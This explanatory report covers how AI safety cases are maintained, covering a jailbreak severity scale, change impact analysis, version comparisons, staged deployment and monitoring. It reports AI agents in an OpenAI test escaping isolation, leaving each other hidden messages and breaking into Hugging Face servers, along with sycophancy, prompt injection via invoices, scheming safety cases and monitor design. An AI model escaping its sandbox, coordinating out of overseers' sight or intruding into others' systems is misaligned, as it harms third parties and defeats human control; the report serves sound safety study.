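Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on.
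- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can't lower the total, but they can raise it, for example when a fix would take a long time or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

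Because the scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have rated highly. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would be rated CJS-0.

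The Amazon technique would also score CJS-0 based on Anthropic's evidence, but near the top for both capability gain and breadth based on the officials' account. The scale can't show who is right, but with it the two sides could have moved from arguing about recklessness to testing together what the technique lets Fable 5 do that other models can't.

Because the baseline moves, if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of anyone else's model counts as a smaller gain, since attackers can already use the poorly protected one. This is a realistic worry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, across four frontier models, the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest.

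The scale is meant to determine how fast a developer responds. For the most severe class, Anthropic will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A new team watches the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. When it announced the rule, Anthropic did not say what tests a preliminary fix must pass or when a finished one must replace it. The Amazon technique would not have qualified for this fast response, so without the order Anthropic could have taken longer and perhaps produced a classifier with fewer false alarms.

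The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped found, has since published a very similar framework. It scores each of the four points from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### What the companies could have known

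OpenAI had the clearest warning. Its testers were uneasy, its staff had discussed sycophancy, and its rules discouraged it. More time would probably not have helped much, because repeating the same tests for another month would not have measured the problem. The company needed to use a different test and decide in advance how much weight to give its testers' doubts.

Anyone could read the new line in Grok's published instructions before the worst posts appeared. The effect of the code change was harder to foresee because it depended on what users were posting on X. xAI might still have caught it by running the new code on live posts for a few hours and having staff read the replies without publishing them.

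Anthropic knew that people would find narrow jailbreaks but could not know which ones. Amazon's researchers found one within days of the launch. Bounty hunters had already made about 100,000 attempts, so they might not have found the same technique even with more time. Anthropic also could not have learned from any safety test that the government would respond to a narrow bypass by restricting the whole product.

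OpenAI could correct GPT-4o quickly because it had the previous version, and xAI could silence one account. The gap in Fable 5's safeguards had existed since launch, so Anthropic could only withdraw the model and leave its customers with older models.

These cases are known because something went wrong in public, and a quick fix that worked would rarely get a detailed write-up, so they don't show that hurried changes usually go wrong. Most of the technical detail comes from the companies, which have reasons to present a fault as narrow and already solved. Nobody has measured how many people the flattering GPT-4o harmed, or established whether any attacker used the Fable 5 bypass before it went offline.

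The cases also differ too much for an average to be useful. OpenAI retrained a model, xAI changed code and instructions, and Anthropic added a classifier under government pressure. To estimate how often an urgent change causes a new fault, researchers would need a list of all such changes, including those that caused no problems, and AI companies don't publish one.

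## How is a safety case updated when part of the system changes?

To update a safety case, engineers find the evidence and assumptions that a change affects, trace which claims depend on them, and repair whatever no longer holds. They call this change impact analysis. It can save a lot of retesting when the system has separate parts and the safety case records how they depend on one another, but it helps much less when the AI model itself changes.

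### Following the links

Tim Kelly and John McDermid set out the method in the 1990s, after Rolls-Royce safety engineers told them how hard it was to see how far the effects of a change reached. Kelly and McDermid (1999), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide the work into five steps:

1. Notice the change. It may be a change to the system, to the rules or to the way people behave. For example, the safety case for a train may assume that drivers respond to a warning buzzer. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption fails although nobody has altered the train.
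2. Record which items in the safety case the change calls into question. These can be requirements, evidence or assumptions.
3. Follow the links. Doubtful evidence casts doubt on the claim it supports and on every claim above that one. A doubtful assumption also casts doubt on all the sub-claims below the claim that relies on it.
4. Choose a repair. Engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions of use or find new evidence. The repair is another change, so it has to go through the same steps.
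5. Rewrite the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

The third step is deliberately pessimistic and lists everything the change might affect. An engineer then decides which of those items it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because one wrong decision can hide all the effects further up the safety argument.

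Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which has to respond within 5 seconds. Engineers had calculated a worst case of 2.7 seconds and measured at most 2.4 seconds in tests. Suppose someone finds a fault in the program that did the calculation. The calculation no longer supports the 5-second claim, but the measurements still do, by a wide margin. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair or redo the calculation with a corrected program. Redoing the calculation is probably the best choice. If the new answer were 2.9 seconds, they would replace the 2.7-second figure and leave the 5-second claim unchanged. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a crumple zone, because it absorbs the damage before the claims above are affected.

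### Adding a payments tool to the office agent

Suppose the firm wants its original email agent, which reads the mailbox and saves drafts, to pay suppliers' invoices as well. Engineers connect a payments tool and add a paragraph about it to the agent's instructions. The bank will accept only payments of up to $500 to suppliers on an approved list. The model, the classifier and the mailbox tools stay the same.

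The top claim is about one particular configuration, so the pessimistic rule casts doubt on everything below it. The engineers then go through the items one at a time:

| Item in the safety case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox permission settings and the log of attempts to send or delete | Keep, after one check | The mail server still refuses these requests, but the payments service might send email of its own |
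| Tests of how often drafts disclose confidential material | Repeat | The model now reads new instructions and a new tool description before it writes |
| Any tests of the classifier alone | Keep, for drafts only | The classifier is the same, but nobody has tested it on payment requests |
| The employee who reads each draft | Keep, for drafts only | The employee does not see payments |
| List of hazards | Extend | It does not cover the loss of money |
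| Top claim | Rewrite | It covers drafting replies and does not mention paying invoices |

The check in the first row matters because some payment services email the supplier a notice that includes a reference written by the payer. If this one does, the agent can now send email through a server that the firm's mail settings don't control, and sub-claim 1 is false. The firm can switch the notices off, but the reference may also appear on the supplier's bank statement, so an invoice with planted instructions could still get the agent to put confidential text there. A better repair is for ordinary software, instead of the agent, to fill in the invoice number as the reference. The engineers then have to check what that repair affects.

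The old draft tests are still a correct record of how the earlier configuration performed, so the firm can keep them as a baseline. However, relabelling the results does not make them apply to the new configuration. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents, separates the record of how an agent performed in a test from whether that record still supports a claim.

The safety case also needs two new claims. Sub-claim 3 is that the agent can pay only payees on the approved list, and no more than $500 at a time. Like sub-claim 1, it depends on settings outside the model. Sub-claim 4 is that at most one payment in 1,000 is for something the firm does not owe, such as a duplicate invoice. This depends on the model's behaviour. To support it with 95% confidence, the firm needs about 3,000 test invoices without a mistake, by the same calculation as for the drafts. Until it has them, it could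 restrict the conditions of use so that the agent only prepares payments and a member of staff approves them.

A formula from Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, helps to show which evidence a later change would affect. Slightly simplified, the expected loss per payment is

P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | H, F)

where F is a wrong payment, H is harm that remains after the safeguards have acted, and S is the size of the loss. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the accounts department fails to recover half of the wrong payments, and the average loss is $300, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.5 × $300, or 15 cents per payment.

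Each factor needs its own evidence. If the firm replaces the model, it must measure the first factor again. It should also check the second, because the accounts department may find the new model's mistakes harder to spot. The bank's limit still caps the loss from any one payment. But an average can hide a severe loss, since one planted instruction might set off 100 payments of $500 overnight. The engineers should therefore add a daily limit to sub-claim 3.

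### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The firm could assess the change because its safety case describes the configuration. Outside reviewers found no such description in Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) checked this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind gave them little help, though it clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

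Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They each read the safety case alone, then checked its logic and evidence together. They also modelled the system themselves, worked out four ways it might cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-arguments.

There is good reason to doubt that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody was hiding anything. An AI model with similar access could do great damage through an ordinary mistake.

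Two other gaps matter more for updating the safety case. DeepMind did not describe the system it had assessed, so the "AI model" might be the language model alone, or it might include memory, tools and safeguards. DeepMind was also vague about the setting, since "internal deployment" could mean use by some DeepMind staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Suppose Google then gives Gemini a long-term memory. The safety case may be unaffected if the assessed system already had one. Otherwise, the tests of situational awareness are out of date, because a model that remembers earlier sessions may know more about where it is running. A reader cannot tell whether the assessed system had long-term memory, so the analysis stops at the second step.

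DeepMind also did not say how long the safety case would hold or what would end it, only that it expected the case to hold in the near future. This is a serious omission because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately improving some of them, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. If Google improves the model slightly every month, the safety case can lapse without anyone noticing, since no single update clearly ends it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would make the safety case invalid.

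An expiry date on a safety case is useful even when the developer describes the system well, because it forces a review that can catch changes nobody noticed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp, whose top claim covers the system and its updates for three months. Such limits are probably rare in AI, since Feakins and colleagues find that most work on frontier safety cases focuses on the moment of deployment.

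Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a release decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research. If it was only research, the missing expiry date did less harm. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

### When the model itself changes

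Kelly and McDermid's method follows links between parts that engineers designed and documented. A neural network has no such parts, so after a fine-tune the pessimistic rule flags every behavioural test, and the engineers have little basis for removing any of the flags.

*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research, finds that even for conventional systems, existing methods flag more items than a change really affects. People in industry still update safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. Researchers have automated part of this work for machine-learning components, but according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), their method works with one particular template for the safety case. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists, as work for 2027 to 2029, a defence demonstration of incremental certification,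 in which engineers recertify a system step by step as it changes.

The safety case may also omit some links. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that one piece of evidence can depend on another in ways the argument doesn't record. AI makes these hidden dependencies more common. If the firm uses the same model to write drafts and to grade them, an update changes both the drafts and the grades, and a worse model's drafts might get higher grades. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional methods assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and people managing each change. An agent can strain all of these assumptions, because AI may produce the evidence and changes may come too fast for people to keep up.

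*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that safety cases for machines such as self-driving cars and drones rely on the model for as few claims as possible. Engineers would put explicit interfaces around the model and concentrate formal proofs on the parts whose correct behaviour they can define. A monitor would hand control to a simpler, verified controller if the model did something unsafe. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show how well the approach would work with a large model.

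The firm already uses the same idea on a small scale. Sub-claims 1 and 3 still hold after any change to the model because the mail server and the bank enforce them. But no server can detect every confidential sentence, so sub-claim 2 will always depend partly on the model. Such boundaries can cover less as tasks become more open-ended.

Another approach is to treat the model as a single part, so that any change to the weights voids all the behavioural evidence and the firm repeats every test. This is the safest rule, and it is practical if most of the tests run automatically. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests labelling each piece of evidence in advance with the effort needed to produce it again. After a change, engineers use that effort and the evidence's importance for safety to decide what to redo first. Software repeats the easy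 checks, and people handle the difficult or critical ones. The firm could rerun thousands of test drafts overnight, but skilled testers might need weeks to try new attacks.

If the firm can't repeat every test at once, it can use its list of hazards to decide which to repeat first. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends linking each part of a safety case to a systematic analysis of how the system could do harm. When the analysis changes, the links show which parts to revise. They can't show whether a particular fine-tune has changed the model's behaviour, so the firm can use them to set priorities but not to justify skipping a test.

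Kelly and McDermid recommend supporting a claim with different kinds of evidence, so that the claim still has support if one kind fails. For a neural network, two sets of behavioural tests provide less protection than they seem to, because one fine-tune can make both out of date. A permission setting combined with a behavioural test provides much better protection.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

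A developer can argue that the new version is no worse than the old one instead of proving again that the whole system is safe. OpenAI apparently relied partly on such a comparison when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Lee and colleagues include this comparison in their "continuous-evolution pattern", a reusable outline for the safety case of a system that keeps changing. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update, and it has four supports:

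- The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and can return to the earlier version.
- Safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- Measurements from actual use are within limits that the developer set in advance.
- Records show that someone checked and approved the revised safety case.

Comparing the new version with the old one is attractive because engineers don't need to know which behaviours the update affected. But the comparison can only show that the new version is no less safe than the old one. If nobody had finished assessing the old version, the comparison doesn't supply the missing part of that assessment.

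The second support is also too easy to satisfy, because a small test rarely finds a statistically significant decline. Suppose the old model leaks confidential material in 1 of every 10,000 drafts and the new model in 1 of every 1,000. In a test of 300 drafts, the new model has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of leaking nothing. Even one leak would not be a statistically significant difference, so the new model could pass despite leaking ten times as often.

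A better test puts the burden of proof on the developer, who decides in advance how much worse the new version may be and then has to show, with a stated confidence, that the decline is smaller than that. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in a different pattern, which they tested on a government system for evaluating tenders. GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human-AI pair was inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pair 3.0%. The difference is less than half a tender, so it is fair to conclude that the new arrangement was not much worse, but not that it was better. They did not test the continuous-evolution pattern in that case study.

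### How small losses add up

Even a well-designed comparison can let a system become much less safe over time. Suppose the firm accepts any update whose leak rate is at most 10% higher than that of the version before it. If every update uses the whole allowance, the rate after *n* updates is

*r* × 1.1ⁿ

where *r* is the original rate. With monthly updates, the rate is 3.1 times as high after a year and almost ten times as high after two. An agent that began at the firm's limit of one leak in 10,000 drafts would then leak in about one in 1,000, although every update had passed.

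This is the worst case, and some updates would presumably make the agent safer. But the firm could not rely on its tests to detect the decline. It would need about 13 million drafts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 leaks per 10,000 drafts.

Harder tests make small changes easier to detect. If planted instructions make the old version leak 10% of the time, the firm needs only about 12,000 prompts per version to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 11%. But the firm then has to assume that the agent's performance under attack predicts its performance on ordinary email.

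The firm can stop the losses from adding up by comparing each update with the last fully assessed version as well as with the previous version. If the firm allows a total rise of 50% from the fully assessed version, four updates of 10% each would pass (1.1⁴ is about 1.46) and the fifth would fail. The firm would then have to reject the update or carry out a new full assessment. It should also set a separate limit for each behaviour.

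### Indicators that trigger a review

Change impact analysis starts only when someone notices a change, and a firm may not know that a supplier has updated a model or plug-in. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) point out that changes in a system's surroundings can also invalidate evidence, and that the effect may not be obvious.

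In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, in which developers connect claims to measurements of the running system. According to Lee and colleagues, these measurements are called Safety Performance Indicators, and software revises parts of the safety case semi-automatically. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a safety case about cyber risks.

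One indicator for the payments tool is the share of payments that the accounts department has to reverse. Sub-claim 4 allows one wrong payment in 1,000. If the share rises above that, the claim is in doubt and the firm reviews it, even if nobody knows what changed.

Leaks are much harder to monitor this way because they are rare. If the agent writes 200 drafts a day and leaks at exactly the permitted rate, the firm should expect one leak every 50 days. A tenfold increase would mean one every five days, so several leaks might occur before anyone was sure of a trend. The firm could instead track how often the classifier blocks a draft, which probably happens more often and gives an earlier warning. A sudden rise might mean that the model has become worse, that more attackers are sending emails or that someone has changed the classifier. A breach should therefore start a review to find the cause.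 A sudden fall should also start one, because the classifier may have stopped working.

Indicators cover only the hazards that somebody thought to measure. The agent could be leaking text through payment references while every indicator for drafts looked normal. Lee and colleagues also doubt that developers can yet run dynamic safety cases for frontier systems at scale. The systems produce too much data, updating arguments automatically is computationally difficult, and developers have no common standards for the software.

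### Permissions that depend on current evidence

Under several proposals from 2026, an agent would lose a permission, or have it restricted, when the evidence for that permission goes out of date. An unfinished update to the safety case would then limit the agent automatically, even if no one had time to meet about it.

Srivastava's method, which appeared in November, would label each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it describes, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. After a change, some evidence would be unaffected, some would need review and the rest would need new tests. The only worked example is an invented agent that gives refunds. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method in practice and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

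Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. If a firm tested a trading agent in calm markets, the tests would still be valid in a crash but would no longer apply. The system would then reduce the agent's trading limits or require human approval, and could restore its authority later. It would also stop an order the agent had queued before the reduction. Shajari built the system and tested it on prepared scenarios with a simulated broker. These tests show that the software can enforce such rules in one field, but not that it would prevent harm in a real market.

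There is a danger that an agent will earn more authority by producing evidence about itself. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, deal with this by fixing a ceiling that no evidence can raise. In their notation, an agent's authority at time *t* is

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

where P_t^prop is the proposed authority and B is the ceiling set by the user. The firm could start the payments agent at $100 per payment and raise this to $500 after good results, but a higher limit would need a new decision by a person. The user also lists the changes that the permission may survive. If the firm switched to another company's model and this was not on the list, the agent would lose its permission to pay even a $5 invoice.

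Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent cannot exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and correctly judges what the action can do. A tampered payments tool that did more than the request indicated would break the second condition. The proof also doesn't show that the agent makes sensible payments below the ceiling, so the firm would still need evidence for sub-claim 4.

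*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) makes a less ambitious proposal that is probably easier to adopt, for agents that office staff build without help from engineers. Levy and Berger describe one that was handling sensitive work in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how they would know if it stopped working correctly, nobody had an answer.

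Each agent would have a named owner, a list of everything it depends on and a "readiness contract". This contract sets minimum conditions, such as access to the right documents and correct answers to a few sample questions. Software would check the conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, and could restrict an important agent that failed. Levy and Berger tried a prototype on six scenarios they had written, and it reached the expected verdict in all six. They have not measured how many real faults it would miss. The prototype is a customised version of ChatGPT, so an update to the underlying model could change its verdicts.

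## How far can staged deployment make up for missing evidence?

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, to larger groups or with wider permissions each time, and deciding before each step whether to continue. It works well for collecting missing evidence about failures that are fairly common and quickly visible, but it reveals much less about rare or slow ones. It also detects irreversible harm only after the harm has happened. Keeping the first stage small protects people outside it only if the system can't affect them.

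### What a stage consists of

Suppose the firm with the office email agent wants to start using the payments tool now. Sub-claim 4, that at most one payment in 1,000 is wrong, needs about 3,000 invoices without a mistake, and the firm has none. It could collect them in use:

| Stage | Access and permissions | What the firm monitors | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts department only. The agent prepares payments and a person approves each one. | Every payment that staff correct, plus some duplicate invoices planted to check that staff are paying attention | 3,000 invoices in a row without a mistake by the agent |
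| 2 | The agent pays regular suppliers up to $100 without approval. | A later check of every payment against the order, and suppliers' complaints | 3,000 more payments without a mistake, then a month's wait for late complaints |
| 3 | The agent pays all approved suppliers up to $500. | Reversed payments, and a check of a random sample | None, but more than one wrong payment in 1,000 triggers a review |

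The firm also has to give someone on duty the authority to halt the agent without asking a manager first, since the agent may pay invoices at night. Rollback is simple here, because the firm can withdraw the payment permission and return to the configuration it has already assessed. Rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already sent, so the firm should keep a list of the payments made in each stage.

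The condition for moving to the next stage matters most in a staged deployment, and the firm should write it down before each stage begins. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering passed a small trial with real users, partly because the trial measured whether people liked the answers.

A good agent will sometimes fail a strict condition. An agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum the firm allows, still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 invoices. The firm could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but it would then need about 4,750 invoices for the same confidence. If it extends the stage only after seeing a mistake, it gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. If it repairs the agent, it has to restart the count because the configuration has changed.

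### What 10,000 clean tasks can show

These figures use the same calculation as the figure for the office agent's drafts, known as the rule of three. After *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor the safety of medicines, explains that regulators require this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

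After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate may be zero, but it could also be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a firm with 100 tasks a day would see about one failure a month, and a product with 10 million tasks a day would have 3,000 failures a day. To be confident that the larger product would fail no more than once a day, its developer would need 30 million tasks without a failure. Collecting them in a first stage with 1% of the traffic would take 300 days.

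Some failures happen whatever the agent does. For example, some payments will be wrong because the supplier sent a wrong invoice. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a group of similar patients who did not get it. Staged deployment makes such comparisons easy, since most users are still on the old version.

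To detect a rise in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

tasks. The 1.96 accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, which means missing one real rise in five. The table shows what this implies for a rise of one half, if the new version handles 100,000 tasks a day:

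| Failure rate of old and new version | Tasks per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 | 2 hours |
| 1 and 1.5 in 10,000 | About 780,000 | 8 days |
| 1 and 1.5 in a million | About 78 million | Over 2 years |

If the old version has handled enough tasks for its failure rate to be known precisely, the new version needs only about half as many tasks for the comparison as it otherwise would. Even so, a large developer may never discover this way that an update has made a rare failure more common, although it can detect an increase in a common failure within a day.

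### Why attackers break the calculation

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent and resemble later tasks, that the configuration stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the firm's checks catch only half of the wrong payments, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. If 10,000 tasks come from 100 customers who each send the same kind of request repeatedly, the sample may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tasks, and the limit is then closer to 3%.

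The most important assumption fails when attackers choose the tasks. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent leak confidential text, and the phrase occurs in one of every million ordinary emails. A stage of 10,000 emails has a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every email and share it with others. The limit of 3/*n* therefore doesn't apply to attackers, even though it was correct for ordinary use.

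Attackers may also wait until a tool is widely installed before making it malicious, as happened with the copied skills described earlier. Those skills would have looked harmless in a small first stage.

### Forecasting failures that a stage is too small to show

A developer can learn more from a small stage by running the same request many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a request the model nearly always refuses may still succeed once in a thousand attempts. They measured each test request's probability of success, *p*, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The highest score among *n* requests tended to rise in a straight line with log *n*. By fitting that line to the ten highest scores in a small test, they could estimate the worst request's probability of success in a much larger deployment.

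The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is useful but imprecise. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The forecast works only if later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Also, the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test can partly solve the problem of differing requests, though not if users change over time. So an early stage could supply realistic requests for a forecast, even when it is too small to show the failure itself.

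Developers can also search directly for rare bad behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of behaviour that a model seldom shows. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour occurs and then fine-tunes the model on those examples. This baseline requires a lot of sampling when the behaviour is very rare, and developers don't yet have a good shortcut.

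### The CrowdStrike update that skipped the stages

The CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The crashes disrupted airlines, banking and healthcare, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*.

CrowdStrike already used staged deployment for its main software, the Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But Rapid Response Content, the rules the sensor uses to detect suspicious behaviour, skipped these stages because attackers change their methods quickly.

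CrowdStrike sent out the faulty rule by the fast route. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could use 21 input values, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The new rule checked that value, which made the sensor read memory it should not have and crashed Windows.

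CrowdStrike had trusted the new rule because of a stress test in March, an automatic checking program and four earlier rules of the same type that had worked. The checking program was itself faulty because it, too, was written for 21 values. The other evidence was accurate, but none of it covered a rule that used the 21st value.

The faulty CrowdStrike update was close to an ideal case for staged deployment. The fault was common, obvious and almost immediate, so a first group of a few hundred machines would very probably have revealed it within minutes. The update also doesn't seem to have been especially urgent. CrowdStrike describes it as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Even in a real emergency, a company could usually spend 15 minutes on a first stage, which would catch faults like this one.

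CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed, and about 99% of the sensors were not back online until 29 July. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger "rings" of customers, waiting and collecting data after each step before continuing or rolling back. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules.

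Staged deployment would not have caught everything, though. The mismatch had been in the sensor since a February release, and sensor releases did go through stages. No rule used the 21st value at the time, so early adopters had nothing to report.

### The Hugging Face incident

A faulty CrowdStrike update could have harmed mainly the early adopters who installed it, but an AI agent in an early stage of deployment may harm people who have never heard of it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities.

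OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June, agents in training found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep most of them isolated. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the server broke down on 4 July, the people who responded did not understand what the agents had been doing. They closed some security gaps, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests.

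By 8 July the agents had a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Some were stuck on very hard or perhaps impossible tasks and began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. Over the next few days they got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

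When OpenAI resumed the tests, it chose to continue a stage without knowing what had gone wrong. The server worked again, but nobody had shown that the agents could no longer communicate or get out.

The models also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, which is common in such tests because the developer wants to know what a model can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. The company later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. So the stage with no public users had the weakest protection, and keeping the public out did not protect Hugging Face.

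Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Transformer the incident was like an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who weren't even passengers. Anthropic later reported that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### OpenAI's stages and monitors after the incident

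By November 2026, OpenAI had strengthened all three of its stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring then. As the model gets wider access, its behaviour and the product's controls matter more. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them.

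A model can pass one stage of deployment without producing the evidence needed for the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* describes OpenAI's rules for models with strong hacking abilities. Such a model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and also needs safeguards against misuse by other people before external release. Months of trouble-free use by employees would be weak evidence that the safeguards against misuse work.

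Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access and use a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI also had agents attack this isolation, and they found flaws that let them escape their virtual machines. OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed the flaws, but they are a good reason to test the isolation repeatedly and not to rely on it alone.

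The monitoring has several layers, so that OpenAI uses little computing power on activity that looks harmless. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model examines what they flag, and an investigating agent can then read the full history. OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers did not flag, in case they miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

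OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That would have left plenty of time to stop the tests.

The result is encouraging, but it probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve their ability to spot this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent validation. A replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. In May a team saw warning signs, and the tests still went ahead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which helped to investigate the incident,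 will now assess OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

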